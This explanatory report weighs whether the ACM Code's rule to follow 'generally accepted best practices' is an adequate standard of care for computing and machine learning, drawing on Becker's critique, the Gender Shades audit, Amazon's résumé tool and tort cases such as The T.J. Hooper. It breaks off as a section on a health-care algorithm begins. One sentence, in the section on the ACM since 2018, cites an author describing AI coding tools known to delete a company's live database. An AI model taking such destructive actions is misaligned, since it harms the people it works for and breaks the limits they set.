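# Is "generally accepted best practice" an adequate standard of care for computing and machine learning?

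## The ACM's rule on best practice and the objection to it

A standard of care is the level of caution a person must reach to avoid blame, or legal liability, for harm. Medicine and engineering each set theirs partly by their own methods. A surgeon who operated as competent surgeons do can offer that as at least part of a defence. The standard in computing is less settled. Most programmers work without a licence, and their methods change every few years. The closest thing they have to a common statement of duties is the Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

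The ACM is a professional society whose president, writing in Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code*, called it "the world's largest organization of computer scientists and engineers". Every member agrees to abide by the Code, and the ACM addresses it to everyone who works in computing, including students and teachers. ACM (2018), announcing the current version, describes the Code as the standard for the profession. That is the ACM's own view, but other bodies have built on the Code. The International Federation for Information Processing, an umbrella group of national computing societies, used it as the starting point for a global code. According to CIPS's *IFIP Launches Global Code of Ethics for ICT Sector*, societies in Finland, Japan, South Africa and the Netherlands planned to adopt all or part of that global code.

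In Principle 1.2 of its Code, "Avoid harm", the ACM tells professionals to follow "generally accepted best practices" to avoid unintended harm. Becker (2018), in *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics*, objected that this is "much too low a bar", and that machine learning (in which engineers fit a model to data instead of writing rules by hand) had already shown this. Whether Becker was right depends partly on what the ACM's wording means and partly on what has happened when people followed accepted practice.

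### The terms

Suppose most landlords in a town fit one battery smoke alarm in the hall and never look at it again. That is *customary practice*, what most people in a field do, whether or not it is good. Suppose also that fire officers and landlords' associations broadly agree on something better, say an alarm on every floor and a test every month. That is *generally accepted best practice*, the methods that a field recommends and broadly agrees on at a given time. The *state of the art* is the most effective precaution technically available at the time, even if few use it. For the landlords, it might be a sprinkler system with a direct line to the fire station, which hardly any private house has.

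Customs, recommendations and available equipment are facts that one can look up, but the *standard of care* is a judgement about what this landlord owed this tenant. A court, or anyone else judging the case, could set it at the one neglected alarm, at the sprinklers, or anywhere between. Best practice improves on custom only where the field's recommendations are good, and they can be wrong even when they are widely accepted.

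Courts can judge care in more than one way. *Reasonable care*, the general negligence standard, is what the court thinks a prudent person would do in the circumstances. A *professional standard of care* compares a professional's work with the practice of competent peers, so an electrician who wired fire alarms as competent electricians do would normally pass. A legislature can also create a *safe harbour*, which protects those who followed a named standard from some or all liability. For example, a statute might bar claims against any landlord with an alarm on every floor, even if everyone agreed that sprinklers would have saved the house.

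The cases use two terms from machine learning. A *proxy label* is a measurable quantity that engineers train a model to predict in place of the thing they care about, such as arrests in place of crimes. The *false positive rate* is the share of people a system flags among all those it should have left alone. This report calls Becker's remedy *critical reflection*, meaning regular questioning of one's own methods and of what the field counts as good practice.

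### From "standards" to "best practices"

Before the dispute arose, ACM (1992) told computing professionals that they "must minimize malfunctions by following generally accepted standards for system design and testing". The duty is to minimise malfunctions, and following standards is the means. This duty covers only failures to work as intended, but a system that works exactly as its designers intended can still hurt people. The ACM addressed that possibility in the next sentence, where it told professionals that they would often need to assess a system's social consequences as well.

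A quarter of a century later, a task force began to revise the Code. It published a first draft in December 2016 in *Making a Positive Impact*, an article in the association's magazine, Communications of the ACM. The draft kept the verb "must" but changed "standards" to "best practices" and "malfunctions" to "errors", and it added development to design and testing in the list of activities. The task force described its main changes at some length but did not discuss the change to "best practices". That change matters, because an engineering standard is usually a numbered document produced by a committee, while a best practice can be anything that enough experts recommend. In the same article, the task force conceded that new technologies can be in widespread use before practitioners are able to see their social and ethical consequences, a point that would later help Becker.

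The second draft, published in Communications of the ACM in 2017, changed "must" to "should" and dropped the mention of errors. The new wording was that professionals "should follow generally accepted best practices for system design, development, and testing". The only purpose still stated for doing so was the general aim of not harming others.

The third draft came with Communications of the ACM's *ACM Code of Ethics*, and members could comment on it until February 2018. The task force cut the list of activities, so the sentence ended at "best practices". In a footnote to its comparison of the two drafts, ACM (2017) explained that it wanted a more general rule, "not just restricted to these three areas". Design, development and testing are the parts of software work with the longest record of agreed methods. ACM did not mention in the footnote that, as a side effect, the rule now also covered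 the choice of training data and the question of whom a system serves badly. The field agreed much less on either in 2018.

The ACM's council adopted the final text on 22 June 2018. Under the version in the official booklet (ACM, 2018), computing professionals "should follow generally accepted best practices", with an exception that was in none of the drafts, "unless there is a compelling ethical reason to do otherwise". The sentence's aim also widened slightly, from avoiding indirect harm to avoiding indirect or unintentional harm.

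| Version | Verb | What professionals follow | Where it applies | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 Code | must | generally accepted standards | design and testing | none |
| Draft 1, December 2016 | must | generally accepted best practices | design, development and testing | none |
| Draft 2, 2017 | should | generally accepted best practices | design, development and testing | none |
| Draft 3, winter 2017–18 | should | generally accepted best practices | everywhere | none |
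| Final Code, June 2018 | should | generally accepted best practices | everywhere | a compelling ethical reason |

Some members disliked the Code's use of "should" instead of "must". By the task force's count in Communications of the ACM, the third draft had "should" in 76 places and "must" in three. The task force defended this wording because the Code states aspirations and because its principles can conflict. If a professional *must* obey two principles and the situation allows only one, that person breaks the Code whatever they do, even when their choice is ethically right. With "should", the professional can choose between the principles and explain the choice.

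By that reasoning, the exception in the final text mostly spells out a permission that professionals already had, since a good ethical argument can already override a "should". It may even have narrowed that permission, because the reason now has to be compelling. The final Code uses "should" for best practice but keeps "must" for a few duties. Professionals must abide by existing laws and workplace rules (again with an exception for compelling ethical grounds), and they must report anything that might result in major risk.

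The ACM never defined "generally accepted" or "best", which fits a wider policy. Commenters on the first draft had asked for exact definitions of terms like "harm" and "public good". Communications of the ACM reported that the task force refused, partly because social values shift and partly because professionals have a separate duty to keep up their skill in ethical analysis. The task force added that regular reflection on what such terms mean might well be part of professional practice. So it had something like critical reflection in mind, but it put the idea in a magazine article about the draft and left it out of the sentence on best practice.

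### Becker's argument

Christoph Becker, of the University of Toronto, devotes most of the paper to attacking Draft 3's new language on intentional harm. That language was added to make clear that members could work in the defence industry. Best practice is the fifth of six concerns and takes up two short paragraphs, followed by a proposed change. In outline, Becker argues as follows.

1. On the question of method, the rule asks professionals for generally accepted practice and nothing higher.
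2. Accepted practice did not prevent the harm that computing has already done. The example is machine learning that reinforces gender inequality and racial bias.
3. A rule against harm sets its bar too low if people can satisfy it and go on causing harm of that kind.
4. So professionals must also question accepted practice and try to improve it, and the Code should commit them to doing so.

Becker does not state the third step, but the argument needs it. It depends most on the second step, for which Becker gives very little support. Becker first asks, rhetorically, how any of these practices has helped so far, and then says that current discussions of machine learning demonstrate the point "in abundance". The section cites no sources. In a later passage on the arms industry, Becker mentions three books on biased algorithms and a news report about Amazon, but does not say what practice anyone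 in them had followed.

Becker's paper, dated 18 October 2018, also quotes the wording of Draft 3, although the final text was almost four months old by then. It discusses one late change, which extended the duty to minimise unintended harm to cover all harm, but does not mention the exception for compelling ethical reasons that the ACM had added one paragraph further down.

These are faults of a short polemic, and the objection might hold despite them. The second step has a more serious gap, because accepted practice can fail to prevent harm in different ways. Developers may have followed the field's best recommendations and done harm anyway, which would count directly against the ACM's rule. They may have done what everyone around them did and ignored better advice, in which case the rule was sound and people broke it. Or the field may have had no agreed recommendation, so the rule gave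 them nothing to follow. We cannot tell from biased software alone which of these happened.

The third step also needs a limit. No level of care short of doing nothing prevents all harm, so an injury by itself does not show that the standard was too low. People die in cars with good seat belts, for example, and nobody concludes from this that the belt's manufacturer was negligent. An injury starts to show that the standard was too low when someone could have set a higher one with the knowledge available at the time and at a cost that was not absurd.

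### What the evidence showed in 2018

Much better evidence than Becker cited was already in print. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three commercial services that classified people as male or female from photographs of their faces. The services came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its product as Face++.

Buolamwini and Gebru first examined the benchmarks, the shared collections of photographs that researchers used to measure their systems. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard benchmark, IJB-A, and 86.2% of another, Adience. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, so a system could fail on a large share of them and lose barely a point of its overall score. A developer who tested on such a benchmark and reported a single accuracy figure would have been following normal practice, but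 would have learned almost nothing about how well the system worked on darker-skinned women.

The two researchers therefore built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Women made up 44.6% of it and people with darker skin 46.4%. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as darker. In the spring of 2017 they ran the portraits through the three services and calculated the error rate for each combination of skin type and sex. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) reports a second test of the services, which Buolamwini ran with Inioluwa Deborah Raji in August 2018.

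| Service | Error, everyone (2017) | Error, lighter-skinned men (2017) | Error, darker-skinned women (2017) | Error, darker-skinned women (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | about 10% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have skewed the results, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at the South African portraits alone. These were of comparable quality and included people of many skin types, and the services still did worse on women and on people with darker skin.

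The last column of the table is as useful to Becker's argument as the one before it. All three companies released new versions within about seven months of the audit, and all three cut their errors on darker-skinned women steeply, though IBM's service still got one in six wrong. Better systems were evidently possible, and the test that exposed the fault needed little more than 1,270 public photographs and a dermatologist. Brendan Klare and colleagues had already tested accuracy by group in *Face Recognition Performance* (2012), and found that several face recognition systems, including commercial ones, were less accurate on women and on Black people. In the 2018 round, Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's service made errors on 31.4% of the darker-skinned women, and the service from Kairos, a smaller firm, made errors on 22.5%. Those figures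 suggest that the companies under scrutiny had improved their products while the field's general practice had changed little.

Still, *Gender Shades* does not quite establish Becker's second premise. The companies had not published how they trained or tested their services, and none of the three documented its accuracy on a public benchmark for this task, so outsiders could not tell whether they had followed the best practice of 2017 or only the custom. The audit also measured errors rather than injuries, and whether a wrong guess about a parliamentarian's sex harms anyone depends on what a customer does with it. The audit does show that the field's usual measure could not detect a failure this large. That finding is narrower than Becker's premise, but it still casts some doubt on a rule that relies on general acceptance.

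The Amazon case, which Becker does cite, supports a different conclusion. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported it in October 2018, relying on five people who knew the project. Starting in 2014, a team at Amazon built software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The engineers trained it on ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men. By 2015 they had found that the software did not rate candidates for technical jobs neutrally. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club, and those of graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers corrected for those terms but could not be sure that the models would not sort by sex in other ways. Amazon eventually disbanded the team.

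Developers ordinarily built such tools by having them learn from past decisions, and still do. This one reproduced a past in which most of the company's applicants were men. To that extent the case supports Becker. But the company found the fault itself and dropped the tool. Dastin's sources said that recruiters had looked at its recommendations but hadn't relied on them alone, while Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. On either account the damage was probably small. One could equally read the episode as a success for another accepted practice, checking a system before trusting it.

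### Replies from the rest of the Code

The ACM can answer that Becker should have read the whole text rather than one sentence. The chairs of its ethics committee warn in the ACM booklet that considering a single principle often leads to incomplete answers, and several passages call for more than accepted practice.

The first of them is in Principle 1.2 itself, a paragraph before the disputed sentence. The ACM writes there that avoiding harm begins with careful consideration of the potential impact on everyone affected by a decision. Becker's first premise is therefore false of the principle as a whole, and Becker had the passage in front of him, since Draft 3 also contained it. The passage's weakness is that consideration is a state of mind. A developer of face analysis in 2017 could have thought sincerely about darker-skinned women, tested the product on the usual benchmark, seen a good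 score and felt reassured. Someone had to build a different test to discover how well the product worked for these women, and the passage gives professionals no reason to distrust the usual one.

The exception for compelling ethical reasons helps a professional who already knows that an accepted method is harmful and wants permission to drop it. It doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed the fault, and unnoticed faults are Becker's main concern. A developer who follows best practice and then adds a further test doesn't need the exception, because they have not done "otherwise". This suggests that the ACM meant best practice as a minimum that professionals may exceed. The ACM does not say so, however, and a manager who wants to do only the minimum can read the same sentence as setting an upper limit.

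One of the worked examples in the ACM booklet supports the generous reading, because it requires more than established measures and formal approval. A fictional researcher called Quinn has linked three anonymised data sets, with an ethics board's approval, and wants to publish the software. According to the ACM's analysis, Quinn should evaluate the merged data by established measures of anonymity. Quinn must also consider how people could link the data to other collections that nobody on the team knows about, and allow for the possibility that the board lacked the technical knowledge to judge the risk.

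Principle 2.5 is the strongest reply, and Becker does not discuss it. In it, the ACM asks for "extraordinary care" in identifying and mitigating the risks of machine learning systems. It says that if professionals cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it often as it changes in use, or not deploy it. The ACM named machine learning only late in the drafting. In 2017 the task force turned down requests for guidance on artificial intelligence, saying that professionals could derive it from the general principles, and in the article on Draft 3 it was still explaining why it had named no specific technologies. The ACM gave no reason for the change, but it probably would not have asked for extraordinary care if it had thought ordinary good practice was enough for machine learning, so it seems to have agreed with Becker on this point before Becker's paper came out.

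The Code does not specify what extraordinary care consists of. Care is extraordinary only by comparison with ordinary care, so a professional would first have to know where ordinary care falls short. *Gender Shades* gave one concrete answer, which was to test each group separately on a balanced set of people. Someone who had read Principle 2.5 but not *Gender Shades* might have thought of this, or might only have repeated the usual test.

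Principle 3.7 comes nearest to a duty to improve the field. For systems that have become part of the infrastructure of society, it requires professionals to ensure that standards of care are developed where appropriate ones do not exist. This applies when a field has no standard, but when a generally accepted standard is wrong, it applies only if someone first declares that standard inappropriate. Principle 2.3 has a similar limit. It includes a duty to challenge unethical rules, but the rules it lists are laws, regulations and employers' policies, and do not include the profession's habits.

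So Becker overstates the case against the Code, which requires much more than accepted practice. But the Code contains no instruction to question generally accepted best practice as such, and the replies all depend on someone having already noticed what is wrong with it. The Code therefore does not deal with a practice that everyone recommends and nobody has thought to doubt, which is a narrower objection than "much too low a bar". How much this matters depends on how often such practices do serious harm, and neither Becker nor the ACM offers evidence about that.

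### The ACM since 2018

The ACM appears never to have answered Becker in print. Becker reports sending a detailed version of the argument to the ACM's ethics team in July 2018 and getting no response. Becker also suggests that an earlier Twitter thread may have prompted the change to minimising "all harm", but says the cause is unclear. The paper's footnote dates the thread to June, but its reference list dates it to July, by which time the council had already adopted the text.

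The 2018 wording also seems to be still in force in December 2026. The Committee on Professional Ethics is responsible for reviewing the Code and recommending updates, and ACM mentions no revision on the committee's page. In mid-2025 ACM still described the Code on its home page as updated in 2018. According to ACM's *FY24 COPE Committee Report*, the committee began exploring the Code's role in the ethics of artificial intelligence in June 2023 and was still doing so a year later. In November 2026 Lee (2026), in *On applying ethics to the LLMs and coding assistants situation*, quoted the opening of Principle 1.2 in its 2018 form. Lee asked whether programmers may use AI tools that have been known to delete a company's live database, and judged such accidents a foreseeable result of using them. The argument rests on the definition of harm and does not involve the sentence on best practice.

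When the ACM has asked for more, it has done so outside the Code. In a statement on responsible algorithmic systems, ACM (2022) told developers of AI to carry out extensive impact assessments before deployment, and said that operators should answer for their decisions whether or not they used an algorithm. The task force had said in Communications of the ACM in 2017 that it would deal with particular technologies in supporting materials, because those are far easier to change than the Code. This arrangement is sensible for a fast-moving field. It also bears on Becker's complaint, because better recommendations from the ACM would raise the standard in Principle 1.2 without any change to its wording, but only if the field came to accept them.

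### Five questions for the cases

Becker's argument and the replies to it both turn on facts about particular failures. Five questions bring out the facts that matter.

1. What was accepted practice at the time? The answer has to separate what most people did from what the field recommended, because the ACM's rule refers only to the recommendations.
2. Did the people responsible follow it? If they did not, the failure says little against the rule, and a good deal about how weakly anything holds people to it.
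3. Did harm result, and to whom? An error rate in a test is a warning. A patient who went without treatment or a family that lost its income is a harm.
4. Did anyone know of a better method, and could the people responsible have afforded it? Without a yes to both parts, a higher standard would have demanded the impossible.
5. Who found the fault? Becker expects professionals to find such faults by reflecting on their own practice. Amazon's engineers did find theirs, but the errors in commercial face analysis came to light because two outside researchers went looking for them.

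## The T.J. Hooper: when a court finds a whole industry careless

Courts had to decide how far accepted practice excuses a defendant long before anyone wrote software. American lawyers usually begin with *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about two coal barges lost in 1928. Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York ruled that an industry's usual practice, however widespread, does not settle how careful its members have to be (Hand, 1932). The facts were less clear-cut than the principle, and they affect how much the principle supports Becker.

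### The storm and the forecasts

On 7 March 1928 the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose left Hampton Roads, Virginia, for New York and New England, each towing three barges full of coal. The weather was fair around midnight on the 8th, when they passed the breakwater at the mouth of Delaware Bay, the only refuge on that stretch of coast. By noon the next day they were in a gale off Atlantic City, and it was too late to turn back. The last barge in each tow sprang a leak, its pumps failed, and it sank on 10 March. Both crews survived.

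Four other tugs with three loaded barges each had left Virginia on the same afternoon, and all four had put into the breakwater on the 8th. The government broadcast weather forecasts twice a day from a naval station at Arlington, and three of the four captains testified that they had picked them up by radio. The captains of the Hooper and the Montrose heard no forecasts. Each had his own radio on board, but the Hooper's was generally out of order and the Montrose's was a home-made set that hardly worked.

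The owners of the coal and the barges wanted the tugs' owner to pay. No statute required a tug to carry a radio receiver. In the trial ruling, *The T.J. Hooper*, Coxe (1931) found no fault with the captains' seamanship and concluded that the negligence claim would fail unless the owner had a duty to supply working radios. Coxe based that duty largely on what other tugs did. One captain had testified that 90% of coastwise tugs carried a set, and Coxe judged the use of radio so extensive "as to amount almost to a universal practice". On this reasoning, the owner lost because it had not followed the industry's custom.

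Hand upheld the result but rejected that account of the custom. He found that only one company equipped its tugs with radios, while other owners left it to their crews. The two judges may well have been describing the same boats, since Coxe counted tugs with a radio on board, whoever had paid for it, while Hand counted owners who supplied one.

Hand therefore had to address the argument that this owner had done what most owners did. He granted that "in most cases reasonable prudence is in fact common prudence". But a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", so it "never may set its own tests", and courts must in the end decide what care requires. A suitable radio cost little and was reasonably reliable if maintained. With one, a captain could learn of dangers he could not discover otherwise, and a tug towing half a mile of barges has little room to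 manoeuvre once a storm arrives. The court held the owner liable, but only for half the value of the lost barges, because the barges themselves had been unfit for the sea.

Hand did not need the broad principle to decide the case. He added that there was "no custom at all" about radios, since some owners had them and some did not, and that where some had thought a device necessary, a court could at least say that they were right. The court therefore held one firm to a precaution that other captains were using on the same coast on the same day, rather than condemning a whole industry. For Becker's purposes, that kind of failure is easier to criticise because a better practice was already in use.

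### What custom can prove

Judges since Hand have generally treated custom as evidence, and either side can use it. An injured person can point to a common precaution to show that the defendant could have taken it too. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) cites a 1982 New York case about a glass shower door, in which the court let the jury hear that shatterproof glass had come into wide use. A defendant who followed custom can offer that as a sign of care, and the jury will often agree, but it may also decide that the whole trade was careless.

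Hand was writing about customary practice, whereas the ACM's rule refers to generally accepted best practice, which is usually better. His reasoning applies to both, because experts who write recommendations can lag behind the available devices just as tug owners can. A manager who reads the ACM's rule as an upper limit asks less of programmers than American courts have asked of tug owners since 1932.

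However, those owners learned from Hand's rule only that a court might find their custom inadequate, not how to tell in advance whether it would.

### The Hand formula

Hand offered something closer to a method in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), another Second Circuit case. In January 1944, two men working from a tug in New York Harbor retied the lines of a row of six barges, and the lines gave way. The barges drifted downriver until one of them, the Anna C, struck a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat. But the bargee, the man employed to look after the Anna C, had gone ashore 21 hours before the accident. Nobody noticed the leak, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour.

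The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too, in which case it would recover less. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability *P* that a barge will break loose, the size *L* of the loss if it does, and the burden *B* of taking adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand put no numbers into the formula. The Second Circuit held only that, in a crowded wartime harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges, it was fair to require a bargee on board during daylight working hours. It left open whether one had to be there at night. Hand suggested that if harbour custom did not require it, perhaps "custom should control", since a barge must not be the bargee's prison. So even Hand was willing to consider following custom on a question about ordinary working conditions.

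The formula applies to software in the same way. In an invented example, a firm sells an app that classifies photographs of moles as harmless or suspicious. The firm has measured the app's accuracy across all its test photographs, but not separately for dark skin, because no competitor measures that. A separate test would cost $40,000. If the app has a serious fault on dark skin, two people will probably get cancer treatment late before anyone notices, and each will lose $500,000. The test would catch 80% of such faults, and repairing one would cost $250,000.

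The burden *B* is the price of the test plus the expected cost of repairs, to be weighed against the expected loss that the test would prevent. Both amounts depend on how often apps of this kind have the fault.

| | If 10% of such apps have the fault | If 5% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected cost of repairs | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Total burden | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss prevented | $80,000 | $40,000 |
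| Skipping the test is | negligent | not negligent |

The calculation does not include competitors' habits. Those habits could still be evidence that the fault is rare, because other firms may have checked and found it so, but they may also never have checked. The answer depends on whether more than about one app in fifteen has the fault, and nobody in this imaginary trade knows, because nobody runs the test. An outside audit such as *Gender Shades* can supply the missing number, and a firm would then find it much harder to defend a low estimate.

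The formula also ignores who bears a loss, so it can't account for the unfairness of an app that fails mainly one group. Negligence law deals best with bodily injury and property damage. If the software had turned down tenants instead of missing cancers, many American courts would have refused to award negligence damages for a purely financial loss, however little the test cost. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan proposed that courts extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries where an AI model has behaved much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

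### When custom deserves trust

Custom still has much in its favor as a standard. A firm can find out what its competitors do before it acts, but it can only guess how a judge will later estimate *B*, *P* and *L*. Judges also decide after an accident, when the missing precaution looks obvious, and they know less about towing than people who tow for a living. The court in *The T.J. Hooper* had unusually helpful testimony, because three captains who had sailed the same route on the same day explained what they did and why. In a dispute about training data, a judge would probably have to choose between hired experts.

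William Landes and Richard Posner argued in *The Economic Structure of Tort Law* (1987) that custom is trustworthy where the likely victims bargain with the people who might injure them, and Richard Epstein developed the argument in a 1992 article on the history of the Hooper case. Suppose that a radio costs a tug owner $50 a year and saves the barge owners who hire the tug $200 a year in expected losses. The barge owners would pay $100 more for a tug with a radio, so the tug owner gains by installing one, and competitors have to follow. A precaution that has not become customary in such a trade probably costs more than it is worth. But strangers whose boats might be hit by a drifting barge do not bargain with the tug owner, so every tug owner may leave out a precaution that would save those strangers far more than it costs.

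By this argument, Hand chose a poor case in which to distrust custom. The barge owner had contracts with both the tugs' owner and the coal owners, and on Coxe's figures most tugs already had radios without a court requiring them. But bargaining works only when customers know what they are buying. Radio was fairly new on tugs in 1928, and a barge owner could not easily tell whether a captain's home-made set would work when needed.

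People scored by an algorithm are mostly in the stranger's position. A landlord buys the screening software and bargains over its price and accuracy, while the applicant may not know which company made it. Applicants cannot pay the maker extra to test the system on people like them. The landlord shares some of their interest in accuracy, since rejecting a reliable tenant may mean losing rent. But if another reliable tenant is next in line, the landlord loses almost nothing, while the rejected family may lose a home. A government office that wrongly flags someone for fraud may be harmed even less by the mistake, and the person cannot take their claim to a competing government.

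The economic argument is stronger where one party makes the tool, uses it and bears the losses from its mistakes. Amazon would have missed good engineers if it had relied on its résumé software, and it dropped the project. Companies that buy a coding assistant for their own programmers can try several and stop using the bad ones. Someone who uses a medical app at home is somewhere in between. They can switch to another app, but they can't see its error rate for people with skin like theirs, and they may learn of a mistake only when they fall ill. Custom among app makers therefore deserves less trust than custom among tug owners did.

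### Medicine's exception and its retreat

For most of the twentieth century, American courts exempted doctors from the rule that Hand applied to tugs. Peters writes in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* that judges held doctors to ordinary reasonable care around 1900, but let them set their own legal standard as their social status rose. A doctor who treated a patient as other doctors customarily did was not negligent. Courts reasoned mainly that jurors lacked the knowledge to condemn a method most doctors used, and that doctors could be trusted to put patients before profit. Arizona's highest court used the second reason in 1985 to explain why doctors could set their own standard and car engineers could not.

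Courts protected doctors who followed common practice, even when the profession recommended something else. Peters, who advised the drafters of a reform he defends in the article, cites research in which nearly half of physicians did not follow clinical guidelines. Fifteen years after a major study had shown that strict control of blood sugar reduces the complications of diabetes, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of tests a year. In states that followed custom strictly, a doctor who ignored generally accepted best practice still had a defence if enough colleagues ignored it too. University physicians told Peters they felt safer using discredited methods along with everyone else than abandoning them early. The ACM's rule would at least have been an improvement, because it refers to what is recommended.

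Peters also doubts that doctors still deserve special trust. Physicians who own a laboratory or an X-ray facility order far more lab tests or X-rays than physicians who do not. The custom is often unclear, because expert witnesses seldom know what share of doctors would have done as the defendant did. One physician-lawyer thought it would take a national survey to find out.

The best-known break with the exemption came in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling was 32 when her eye doctors tested the pressure in her eyes, and by then she had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Their profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The Supreme Court of Washington State held the doctors negligent even though they had followed this practice. It quoted Hand and reasoned that the test was simple, inexpensive and harmless. But it did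 not compare the cost of about 25,000 tests, and of any false alarms, with one person's sight, as Hand's formula required, and that comparison might have favored the doctors. The state's legislature responded in 1975 with a statute meant to restore the professional standard, and few courts elsewhere have been as willing to require a particular test.

English judges at first deferred to doctors even more. John Bolam broke both hips during electric shock treatment, which his doctors gave without restraining him or using a drug to relax his muscles. Doctors disagreed at the time about whether to take these precautions. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if that body is a minority. The jury found for the hospital. Forty years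 later, in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, the House of Lords added that the supporting opinion must have a logical basis. Judges may now reject expert opinion that lacks one, although the Lords expected them to do so rarely, and the family in that case lost.

In the United States, the change came more through the wording of the test than through dramatic verdicts. Peters found that by 2000 about 40% of states judged physicians by what a reasonable physician would have done instead of by what physicians usually do. In 2024, the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved a new medical part of its Restatement, a summary of the common law that courts often follow but do not have to. The new part defines reasonable care as the skill and knowledge that similar clinicians regard as competent. According to an abstract in the Institute's *A New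 Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), this rule sometimes lets juries override a custom that falls short of contemporary standards. States may adopt the rule slowly or in part, and for now many courts will rely heavily on prevailing practice.

Doctors thus keep some of their privilege, because the test still depends on what their peers consider competent. But they can no longer count on avoiding liability merely because many others do the same thing. Only some of the old reasons for deference apply to computing. Jurors know as little about model training as about surgery, perhaps less. But AI engineers have no licence to lose and no professional board to discipline them, and Hurwitz and Lu think courts will therefore be less willing to defer to them, despite proposals to treat AI developers as professionals.

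### Published standards in technology cases

*The T.J. Hooper* concerned an unwritten habit. Modern engineers more often defend themselves with a document, such as a safety standard that a committee of experts has agreed on. Such standards are closer to what the ACM means by best practice, and Hurwitz and Lu studied how courts treat them. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for terms such as "industry standard" near "liability", and selected by hand 107 cases in which a court discussed standards in a relevant way. Hurwitz and a research assistant summarised each case. Hurwitz then gave ChatGPT the summaries and detailed outlines, used it to look for further patterns and draft the analysis, and revised the draft.

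They found that compliance with a standard is "almost never conclusive", and that breaking one is rarely enough by itself to establish liability. In a 2022 Michigan case, for example, the court treated an electrical safety code as "mere evidence" of whether a power company had taken care. Similarly, a federal court in Georgia let the jury weigh international machinery standards as one factor among several.

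The survey's sample is not random, and it leaves out unreported decisions and the many disputes that settle. Hurwitz and Lu describe patterns but do not count how often defendants who had complied won. Some details also need checking. One footnote attributes to Hand's opinion a phrase about "collective and cumulative learning" that is not in it. Still, the main finding agrees with what American courts have long said about custom, and it would take many contrary cases to overturn it.

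There are exceptions in both directions. Where a legislature has created a safe harbour, compliance can end the case. Michigan long had such a rule for drugs that federal regulators had approved, until its legislature repealed it in 2023. Federal safety rules also sometimes bar a claim under state law. Pennsylvania's courts instead exclude evidence that a manufacturer met industry standards in suits over defective designs, where it can be liable without having been careless. They think this evidence would distract jurors from the product itself.

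Courts have also decided what a standard that appeared after an accident can be used to prove. In a Mississippi case, an electrical standard from 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry had known in 1974. But a federal appeals court let an expert cite a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible earlier. Critics of past machine learning need the same distinction between what was feasible and what was known. The existence of a good test today may show that someone could have run it in 2015, but not that developers then knew they should.

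### What this means for AI suits

Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to enter court mainly through expert witnesses, who will use them to explain what a competent developer does. A company that followed the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, could cite that as evidence of prudence but could not count on winning. The injured person could answer that the framework was inadequate, or that the company's process missed the danger that caused the injury. Hurwitz and Lu add that custom is persuasive partly because it reflects accumulated experience, and AI standards are too new to reflect much. They leave open that courts may be tempted to accept a well-known framework as good enough, since jurors would otherwise have little to guide them.

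None of the AI rulings they discuss depended on whether a developer had followed industry practice. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot over the death of her teenage son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the main claims proceed but declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. By January 2026 the parties had reportedly settled, so no court decided what precautions the company should have taken.

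*Benavides v. Tesla*, about a fatal crash involving the company's driver-assistance software, came somewhat closer. Tesla wanted to show that its system required a driver's full attention, and the judge let it cite an engineering standard that sorts automated driving into levels. In August 2025 the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. This fits the survey's pattern only loosely, because the standard defines terms and does not prescribe precautions.

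More rulings will probably follow. Ramakrishnan lists a first batch of suits against chatbot makers, several filed in 2025, and argues that negligence and related law will largely govern the most advanced AI until legislators regulate it more closely. Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from looking for risks and disclosing them. For example, if the maker of the mole app ran the test, found the fault and sold the app anyway, it would have produced the best evidence against itself. If it never ran the test, an injured user would have to prove that the test was worth running and would have found something. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate such risks properly, without waiting for someone to sue.

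## A health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The mole app is invented, but American hospitals have used a real tool with a fault that a simple comparison between groups would have exposed. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a commercial program that helped choose patients for extra care. It found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. This bears on Becker's claim that accepted practice has failed to prevent harm, because the manufacturer had built its tool much as the rest of the industry did.

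### How the tool chose patients

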